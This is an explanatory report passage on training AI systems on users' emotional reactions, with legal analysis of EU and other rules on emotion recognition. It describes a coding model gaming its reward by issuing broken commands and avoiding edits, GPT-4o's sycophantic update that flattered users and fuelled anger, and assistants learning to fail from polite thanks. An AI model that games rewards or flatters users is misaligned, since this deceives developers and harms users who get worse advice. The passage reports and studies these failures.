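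*HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which speech becomes more emotional but harder to understand. Its system separates the words from how they are spoken, rewards the two separately and keeps a KL penalty. A speech recogniser transcribing the output got 4.0% of words wrong with the full system, 3.8% without the emotion rewards and 13.6% without the content rewards.

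The system did well on automatic measures of emotion, but those measures closely resemble what it was trained to improve. Eighteen listeners, who provide a more independent check, rated its naturalness 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for CosyVoice2, the software it was built on. This advantage is small, since the ratings had standard deviations of about 0.3. A competing system scored slightly higher on how well the emotion suited the words, 3.69 to 3.65.

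Part of the emotion reward came from emotion2vec+, which labelled most mildly frustrated voices as neutral in another test. Speech software trained with such a detector may get little reward for expressing mild frustration correctly, even without reward hacking.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repaired a chatbot's reward in a similar way. In *Echo-N1*, they trained a companion chatbot partly on a judge of how human its replies sounded. A judge trained on isolated sentences rewarded replies that had a human style but didn't fit the conversation, so the researchers trained it on whole exchanges, including some in which they had replaced the user's last message with one from another conversation.

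### Did anyone measure the feeling?

The experiments produced examples of all three failures: the detector was fooled, the signal of an emotion appeared without the emotion, and a person's mood improved but the person was no better off.

| Result | Most likely failure | Evidence apart from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth clicks in emotional speech | Fooled detector | Listeners' ratings |
| Smiles at a scribble | Signal without liking for the drawing | Choices between drawings |
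| Positive replies to the cheerful chatbot | Signal without the feeling, or a good mood without a better conversation | Users' ratings of the bot |
| Endorsing people at fault | Better mood, but bad advice | Verdicts of Reddit users |

The last classification assumes that real validation-seekers would feel better, as the simulated ones did. The table omits the BlenderBot experiment because choosing for joy caused no clear failure of this kind, though the off-topic questions may have been a mild failure.

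None of these experiments compared the emotion score with users' reports of how they felt. The drawing study came closest, since people's choices showed they liked the new sketches better, but someone can prefer a drawing without being amused by it. In the study of cheerful chatbots, the 90 raters judged the bot's empathy, not their own mood. Asking them how they felt before and after each chat would have helped show whether the bot had cheered them up or only prompted them to be polite.

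## Do chatbots in use learn from their users' emotional reactions?

Chatbots on the market learn mostly from their users' clicks and other behaviour rather than detected emotion. Software that estimates users' satisfaction seems to be used mainly for monitoring. One company has advertised a voice assistant that learns from detected emotion, but its announcement included no results.

### Four signals from one conversation

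Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to send her sister an angry message about an inheritance, and it tells her she has every right to. The company could record her reaction in four ways.

| Signal | What it consists of | Her reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
| Continued use | Whether she stays, comes back or uses what she got | 20 more minutes of chat |
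| Inferred satisfaction | Software's estimate of how she would rate the conversation | 4 out of 5 |
| Detected emotion | An emotion score for her words or voice | "Anger, 0.8" |

A user may click "like" on a chatbot's reply and still be furious. Training the chatbot on that click would make such replies more common, while training it on a score of the user's joy would probably make them rarer.

Inferred satisfaction is about the chatbot's help, while a detected emotion can be about anything. The two are easy to confuse because software can estimate both from the same text. But a dissatisfied user may calmly point out a wrong date, and a grieving user may be grateful for help with a eulogy.

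Companies can train a model on any of these signals or only monitor them. Even monitoring becomes a weak form of optimization if staff release only the versions that score well, as an advertiser does when choosing between cuts of an ad.

### The thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

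OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI did not estimate by how much.

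An invented example shows how a new reward can have this effect. An honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. Raising approval's share to 50% puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.70 to 0.60.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly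 on the same signal. If users click thumbs-up for flattery in the training data, they will probably do so in a trial too.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to block launches over sycophancy even when user trials look good.

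The signal was a button that users chose to press, and neither account mentions an emotion detector. Scoring users' joy might even have discouraged the replies that fuelled anger, though it would probably have rewarded flattery just as much.

### A coding model that learns from its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on whether programmers keep its work, change it or complain. Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from live sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

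Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted command to read a file or run a program, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so they brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures.

Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

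In a trial with users, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this kind of training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor must therefore have some way of recognising dissatisfaction in text. Jackson and colleagues present the drop in these messages as a measure of success and do not list it among the rewards.

Cursor had earlier used live feedback to train Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and users typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

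Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught when the users are real, because people trying to get something done notice when a model cheats. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. It is less reassuring for personal advice, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice on what to write to her sister may not learn for months that the message was a mistake.

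### Estimated satisfaction and detected emotion

Intercom sells a customer-service chatbot called Fin and software that rates conversations from 1 to 5 without asking the customer. Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* lists six kinds of evidence for the rating, including the quality of the answers, the customer's effort, and strong emotions such as joy, gratitude or anger. The software scores chats and emails but not phone calls. Intercom's *CX Score is now more actionable than ever* (December 2025) announced an update whose criteria included emotion.

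Intercom's *CX Scores* explains that the company trained and tested the software to agree with experienced support professionals who had reviewed thousands of conversations. A score of 4 therefore predicts an expert reader's opinion, which may differ from the customer's. Fin nonetheless says the score measures how customers feel about the support they received.

Intercom offers the CX Score as a reporting tool. Managers can check whether the score rises after they rewrite a help page, and compare their results with those of other companies in their industry. They may end up optimizing the score this way, but far more slowly than a training run would.

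Intercom seems to rely on a different signal for training. VentureBeat reports that the company used reinforcement learning based on whether customers' problems were resolved. Fin also has a small model that classifies customers' replies as positive, negative or no feedback. Intercom describes how that model interprets replies but doesn't say whether its labels are used as rewards.

Hume AI has gone furthest in saying that it would train on emotion. *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* introduced a voice assistant that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The assistant adjusts its words and tone to the emotions users express. Alan Cowen, the company's chief executive and one of the researchers behind the large webcam study, criticised other AI systems for relying on superficial and error-prone human ratings,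 and wanted AI to learn directly from "proxies of human happiness". This approach resembles Hibbard's 2001 proposal, on the scale of a product.

The announcement did not explain how a user's reaction became a reward, and Hume's later statements describe other signals. Hume AI trained a later version, EVI 3, with reinforcement learning to improve the voice qualities that people prefer. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* recommends a reward based on human raters' judgments of recordings, the kind of feedback Cowen had found limiting. It also recommends keeping this reward separate from the one for completing the task, so that a model can't make up for abandoning the task by sounding warm.

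Raters have an advantage over a live happiness score when an assistant has to give bad news. They can recognise that the assistant was kind and clear in telling a caller that their operation was cancelled, even though the caller was upset afterwards.

### How a complaint becomes training data

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, at 1% to 3%, and notes that their opinions are often extreme. Many more users reveal what they think in their next message. GPT-4 labelled 12% of about 89,000 logged ChatGPT conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. It had derived its criteria from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, so its labels still depended indirectly on explicit feedback.

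DRIFT turns the complaints into pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary, gets 300 words and objects. The long summary becomes the *rejected* answer. The model being trained then reads the conversation, including the objection, with an instruction to do better. Its new attempt becomes the *chosen* answer. Training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely by reducing

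loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. π gives an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ gives it under a fixed reference model. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If the two models start out identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, if the chosen answer becomes three times as likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely, the bracket equals log 6 and the loss falls to about 0.15.

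DRIFT assumes that an answer generated with the complaint as input is better than the one that caused the complaint. The formula includes no emotion score or measure of quality.

Wang and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model by comparing its answers with another model's. Training raised its win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%. After correction for answer length, the rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers. The study used archived conversations and did not involve a live product.

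Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels altogether. In their example, a user wants a yes or no to the question of whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user repeats that the answer should be only yes or no. The model then recalculates the probability of each word in its reply as if it had already seen this objection. The training signal for each word is

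*A* = log[*p*(word, given the conversation and the objection) / *p*(word, given the conversation)]

If the extra word "water" had a probability of 0.5 before the objection and 0.05 after it, *A* is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. It has little or no such effect on "yes".

After training on 14,000 real conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on the length-corrected comparison. A model half that size improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding questions.

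This method could reinforce replies that draw emotional reactions, even without an emotion detector. If a user answers a flattering reply with "you're the only one who understands me", the model may rate the flattering words as more likely once it sees that answer, and training would then strengthen them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever the user wants from the reply. For someone who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, that would include false reassurance.

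### Useful complaints and misleading thanks

Users' complaints contain information that models lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that users had criticised, both with and without access to the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

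A language model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, which favours revisions by a model that had been given the complaint. Its verdicts also agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, at 0.24 out of 1. A second test is more convincing because the researchers planted errors in correct answers, so they knew what needed fixing, and agreement with the annotators was 0.81. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

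The useful part of users' feedback was apparently their description of what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise, as well as criticism that applied to only one person, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. About half of the criticism was of this kind, and training on it could impose one user's preferences on everyone. Their experiment supports learning from the content of complaints, but it involved only revision, not training, and provides little evidence about the value of knowing how upset the user was.

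Nightly training on users' reactions can go wrong. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small shopping assistants handled 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In some runs, the judge was a detector that received the user's request and reaction but not the result.

An early version of the detector classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The next version, built partly to handle such cases, still counted it as a success when users politely gave up. Three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed after learning from these errors on the first night.

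A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five assistants performed almost as well as those that learned from the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, although their lessons were still mostly correct. By day 60 they were no better than assistants that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to the assistants having too few lessons.

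Better detection could not solve the problem in a second set of tasks, because customers saw only the conversation and could not check whether the agent had done what it promised. The detector classified their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. These customers may really have been satisfied, so an agent trained on a perfect measure of their satisfaction would still learn to fail.

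Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping task, assistants did worse when more of their lessons came from failures, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The users were simulated, and the models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. A larger model with regular tests might not collapse in the same way, but it too would get no information from customers about failures they hadn't noticed.

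### Users who prefer worse advice

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel also can't easily check whether its advice is good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, the models on average told 51% of the writers that they were not at fault.

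Cheng and colleagues then tested how such affirmation affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person most people had judged to be wrong. Each then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the majority. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic groups' average ratings differed from the other groups', on scales from 1 to 7.

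| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People in the sycophantic groups also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They may have been less willing to make up with the other person because the sycophantic replies mentioned that person and their point of view less often.

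A company that trained on these quality ratings, or on whether people came back, would therefore reward the replies that made users less willing to apologise. In the imagined conflicts, those users were also more convinced of something that most people thought was false. This is good evidence that pleased users can be worse off. The evidence is weaker for the real conflicts, because no outsider established who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured only what people intended immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone made up or lost a friend.

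Cheng and colleagues tested 11 finished models and did not trace their behaviour to a particular reward, so the results are not evidence that the models learned from detected emotion. People tend to prefer agreement, so training on clicks or on paid raters' choices could produce the same flattery. The experiment with validation-seeking simulated users shows that an emotion reward can also produce flattery, but it does not show that any company used one.

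### Could a chatbot optimize for well-being instead?

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that optimizes for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They compare this mode to a mentor or therapist, whom people trust partly for being willing to tell them things they don't want to hear.

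Users would opt into this mode and choose the chatbot's role in it. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. To avoid paternalism, the chatbot would have to justify its objections, and the user could overrule them. The company would judge the mode by later outcomes, such as whether people have fewer regrets, make progress towards their goals or get on better with others.

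Such outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, so developers train on quick proxies such as engagement. Suppose the woman with the inheritance dispute reports feeling better after a month. By then she may have exchanged 300 messages with the chatbot, started a new job and talked to her sister. The company has no good way to tell which replies, if any, to reward.

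Anderson and colleagues point out that validated questionnaires can measure several of these outcomes. But a chatbot could learn to influence how people answer them. If it convinces the woman that she was right to send the message, she may report no regret even though her sister no longer speaks to her. Cheng and colleagues' participants became more certain that they were right after talking to a flattering model, so flattery might improve a regret score. A chatbot could also raise "progress towards goals" by talking people into easier goals. Hibbard gave up long-term life satisfaction as a goal for AI for much the same reason.

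Detected emotion may return as one measure of well-being. The *Guiding Principles* of the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit linked to Hume AI, measure well-being by what people report feeling and by proxies such as health, achieved goals and emotional expression. They warn that an AI system rewarded for someone else's objective, such as sales or engagement, can learn to exploit its users' emotions. Hume AI requires commercial users of its software to follow the nonprofit's guidelines, according to the company's *Use case guidelines*.

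Many algorithms already maximise the time people spend on an app. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), Cowen argued that they should treat anger as a sign that something is wrong, not as engagement. The BlenderBot experiment offers some support, because predicted joy was a safer target than continued conversation.

A target can be better than engagement and still measure well-being poorly. Of the proxies on the Hume Initiative's list, emotional expression is the one a chatbot can change most quickly. A chatbot can make someone laugh with a single reply, but better health or a repaired friendship takes far longer and depends on much besides the chatbot. A model rewarded for all of these together would probably learn to make people laugh first.

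## Which uses does the law forbid or restrict?

The EU's 2024 AI Act forbids a call centre from using software to judge from an agent's voice whether she is angry, but allows it to use the same software on her customer. The Act's rules on emotion recognition depend on what data the software uses, what it infers and where people use it, not on how accurate it is.

### What counts as emotion recognition

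The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice or heartbeat. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) count the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of a written text, so software that infers a customer's anger only from what he writes is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

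The software must also infer a feeling. By the Commission's reading, a broadcaster uses emotion recognition if its software concludes that newsreaders are happy, but not if it only counts how often they smile. Software that infers anger is still covered if anger is called an "attitude". Pain and fatigue fall outside the definition because the Act treats them as physical states.

The exclusion for smiles leaves a gap. A shop could apparently pay its staff by the number of smiles a camera counts, as long as it didn't use the count to infer how they felt. The staff would have as much reason to fake smiles as under a happiness score.

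The meaning of biometric data is also open to dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, uses the term only for data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, and the Commission concludes that the ban can cover a detector that cannot identify anyone. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble that calls for interpreting the term in light of the GDPR. If the GDPR's narrower meaning applied, the ban would not cover many emotion detectors. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still adopt the narrower meaning.

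### A ban, a high-risk category and a duty to inform

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One reason for the ban is doubt about the science. The Act's preamble lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four criteria in Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions. The other reason is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse, which would still be true if detectors became perfect.

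The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, contractors, volunteers and job applicants. An employer in the EU therefore can't use software to read candidates' emotions from their faces in an interview, and a supermarket can't use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data-protection authority also includes home working and online learning, and thinks the ban covers intentions as well as emotions. The ban's text mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether an employer could use video calls to predict who is about to resign.

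The exceptions are narrow. An employer can't monitor staff for burnout or general stress, even to help them. It may measure stress or poor concentration where these would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machines or chemicals, but can't use the readings to judge anyone's work.

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal, but the Act classes it as *high-risk*. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, will have to manage risks, test accuracy, make human oversight possible and monitor performance after the sale. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must tell people when they are exposed to them. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, this duty is in addition to the information that data-protection law requires.

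The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, so articles written before the change often give the wrong date. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
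| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

Even newer accounts differ on when the amendment was adopted. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself is dated 8 July and cites June decisions by the Parliament and the Council. Both give the same start date for the high-risk rules.

Most systems on the market before December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. This could discourage vendors from fixing flawed systems. For example, if customers learn to exaggerate their anger, a vendor that redesigns its detector in response might have to meet the new requirements, while a competitor that keeps its outdated detector would not. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

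### Five cases

The table applies the Act to five uses of detectors like those in the earlier sections.

| What the software analyses | Emotion recognition? | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of a consenting advertising panel | Yes, if it infers feelings | Legal, probably high-risk |
| A customer's voice | Yes | Legal, high-risk |
| An agent's voice | Yes | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
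| A transcript of the agent's words | Probably not | Legal, but probably high-risk as a tool for managing workers |
| A tired driver's eyelids | No | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |

The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a games company that records players' faces, posture and gaze to find out when they are excited or frustrated, then uses the results to improve the game. The Commission would classify this as high-risk. The guidelines don't give an advertising panel as an example of emotion recognition, but a company that tests advertisements on volunteers does much the same thing, and the volunteers' consent wouldn't change the category. If the company tested them on its own employees, it could fall under the workplace ban.

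The Act clearly covers software that infers emotions from smiles. Facial-coding companies might reply that their software detects only smiles. If an analyst then uses those smiles to tell a client that viewers enjoyed a joke, the analyst has inferred an emotion, and it is less clear whether the Act covers the software.

The customer and the agent on a phone call both supply biometric data, so the law treats them differently only because of the workplace ban. The Commission explicitly allows a call centre to detect a customer's anger or impatience, for instance to help agents cope. Its draft classifies such software as high-risk even if the company uses the results only for statistics. The agent depends on the company for her wages. A customer can usually hang up, but may not feel free to do so when she needs an answer from the only electricity supplier in town.

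Telling the agents about the software doesn't make it legal to analyse their voices. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* stresses that a deployer can meet the duty to inform and still break the ban. A company that wants to analyse only customers would have to keep the agents' side of the recording out of the emotion detector, or at least make sure the detector doesn't track them.

The transcript is the hardest of the five cases. The Commission gives software that assesses the tone of a written article as an example of text analysis outside the ban. A transcript is also text, but it comes from a recording of the agent's voice. The most natural reading is that the company may score the words, because the speech recogniser that produces them infers no emotion. A model that takes in the audio directly would be different, since it could use the tone of voice even if its developer mainly wanted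 it to follow the words.

Comcast says it turned off pitch and tone analysis, which in the EU could have taken its software outside the ban. Agents would still have had to say the words the software rewarded. Managers may not know which kind of software they have bought, because "sentiment" or "empathy" on a dashboard could be based on words or voice. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* urges contact centres to understand the difference.

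Scoring transcripts may still create other legal duties. The Commission's web page on the *AI Act* lists tools for managing workers as a separate high-risk category, which doesn't depend on biometric data. Software that ranks agents by friendliness would probably fall into that category, so its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027.

Drowsiness detection falls outside the definition of emotion recognition, though separate vehicle-safety rules apply to it. A camera that only follows the driver's gaze doesn't infer an emotion either. For the same reason, the Commission allows eye tracking in online exams, as long as the software doesn't also detect anxiety. If a lorry's camera also detected anger, the employer would need to show that detecting it served safety.

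Employers can't use stress readings collected under the safety exception to calculate a driver's bonus. The Act's rules on emotion recognition don't prevent them from using drowsiness alerts this way, because detecting drowsiness isn't emotion recognition, but data-protection law and the rules on managing workers may still restrict it.

### A Hungarian bank that ranked its callers by anger

European regulators could act against emotion detection before the AI Act. In February 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (reported as between €650,000 and €700,000) under the GDPR.

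The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a case summary published by the board of European data-protection authorities, describes the system. The bank recorded all its customer-service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days. The investigation covered the period from May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

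The bank had not told customers about this analysis, and they had no way to object to it. Its own impact assessment had found a high risk to their rights, but the bank had not put the listed safeguards into practice. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

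CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank also used the results to rate the work of its call staff. The authority wanted the bank to weigh interests separately for employees because of their subordinate position. Under the AI Act, using the system on employees would now be illegal if it inferred their emotions from their voices. Using it on customers would be legal, but the bank would have to inform callers and still comply with the GDPR.

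The bank's secrecy meant that customers didn't know sounding angry could get them a call back, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Companies must now inform their callers, which also hints that tone of voice may matter. This is fairer to callers, but it may make the scores less reliable, especially if callers can guess how the company uses the scores. That gives companies another reason not to rely on them too heavily.

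### Principles in Britain, consent in Illinois

The UK has relied on existing regulators to apply general principles. A 2023 government white paper set out five: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to challenge a decision. A regulator could use these against a call centre that hides its scoring rules, but the white paper doesn't make a fixed distinction between agents and customers, or between voices and text. This avoids some of the AI Act's odd results but leaves employers and workers less certain about what is allowed.

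British data-protection law, which closely resembles the GDPR, also applies. In 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, warned organisations about the risks of emotion-analysis technology and said it had yet to see any that met data-protection requirements. The AI Act also covers British companies that sell AI systems in the EU, because it applies to providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

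In the United States, two Illinois laws require consent. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. The act might cover software that maps points on a face, but it probably doesn't cover software that measures only pitch and loudness. The state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

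An Illinois employer may be able to score an applicant's enthusiasm if the applicant agrees, while an employer in the EU can't score it from the face or voice even with consent. Requiring consent gives applicants some protection against secret analysis, but those who need the job will probably agree.

### Does any rule address optimization?

Most of these rules apply to detecting emotions, not to rewarding a product for changing them. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks does not count as emotion recognition because it detects no emotion, and one rewarded for joyful words in its users' messages does not because it uses no biometric data. An assistant that learned from its users' tone of voice, as Hume AI once announced, would be high-risk because it detects emotion, not because of how it is rewarded. Under the European Commission's draft, AI companions that use only language are likewise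 not high-risk as such, but they may become so if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

The ban sometimes prevents products from optimizing for emotion because it forbids them from detecting it. The robot tutor that was rewarded for preschoolers' apparent enjoyment and engagement could not legally read those emotions from their faces in an EU school today. The Commission would allow a language app to read emotions if people chose to use it at home, but not if a school required it, even if the reward were the same in both cases.

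The closest thing to a rule about incentives is an example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its agents if the results don't go to the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. An agent could then practise sounding warmer without her pay depending on the score. But the Act itself has only medical and safety exceptions, so an employer who follows the training example is relying on non-binding guidance.

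The high-risk rules may also help a little. They require developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. They also require monitoring after the sale, which could reveal that a score no longer tracks what it once did, provided that the company compares it with something other than more scores. Neither requirement limits how strongly a company may reward a high score or respond to detected anger, although Yu's model of exaggerating customers suggests regulating this.

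The ban on harmful manipulation addresses the effects of optimization more directly. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company couldn't escape the ban just by showing that it only wanted to make users happier. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age, a disability or their economic situation.

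These bans apply whether or not the software detects emotions. The European Commission says that the workplace ban does not cover "intelligent billboards" or personalised advertisements that respond to customers' emotions, but that the manipulation ban might. However, the manipulation ban would be hard to apply to a poster that adapts until passers-by smile, because an ordinary advertisement seldom causes the significant harm the ban requires.

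The prohibition more plausibly covers flattering chatbots, but a violation would be difficult to prove. In the inheritance dispute, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique, that it impaired the woman's judgement, that she would not otherwise have sent the message, and that the quarrel was a significant harm. She might well have sent it without encouragement, and she may still think the chatbot gave her good advice.

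## How can a product use the signal without losing sight of the state?

The law allows companies to optimize many emotion scores, so it is largely up to them whether a score still reflects what a person feels. The table compares five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the score only for diagnosis | People or programs learning to raise it | The score may still be wrong |
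| Check it against a measure that nobody optimizes | Gains that exist only in the score | Both measures may share an error |
| Limit the optimization | Extreme cases in which the detector fails | Smaller, steady distortions |
| Combine signals that fail in different ways | Tricks that work on one detector | Tricks that work on all of them |
| Let people see, contest and switch off the score | Mistakes about individuals | People who know the rule can game it |

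### Keeping the score out of pay

A call centre can use low sentiment scores to find calls worth listening to. If many of them are about the same confusing bill, it can rewrite the bill. Agents have little reason to use phrases just to raise the score as long as their pay and promotion don't depend on it.

By contrast, Cox Communications and Teleperformance use AI to measure agents' empathy and include the scores in performance reviews, according to Bannon. Union contracts can prevent this. Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* describes Communications Workers of America (CWA) contracts that require notice of monitoring and limit its use to coaching, not discipline. Such terms can be enforceable. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* reports that journalists at Politico won an arbitration after management introduced AI tools without following the agreed safeguards.

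An employer who does reward the score should avoid ranking agents against each other. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment with more than 80 workers who phoned donors, found that paying people for outperforming their colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did. The competitive pay also led to considerable cheating and sabotage.

### Optimizing less, and on more than one signal

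According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimization can be useless or harmful when a detector's errors have heavy tails. Companies rarely know whether their detector's errors do, so limiting optimization is a precaution.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 software-generated cuts of an advertisement, and one has the highest predicted smile score only because of a model error. If the agency picks at random from the top 100, it will run that cut one time in 100 instead of every time. But when the model's errors are harmless, picking at random produces a smaller gain. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for predicted smiles, the average sales effect would fall from 0.78 to 0.42 standard deviations above a typical cut's. The KL penalty in chatbot training is a similar compromise.

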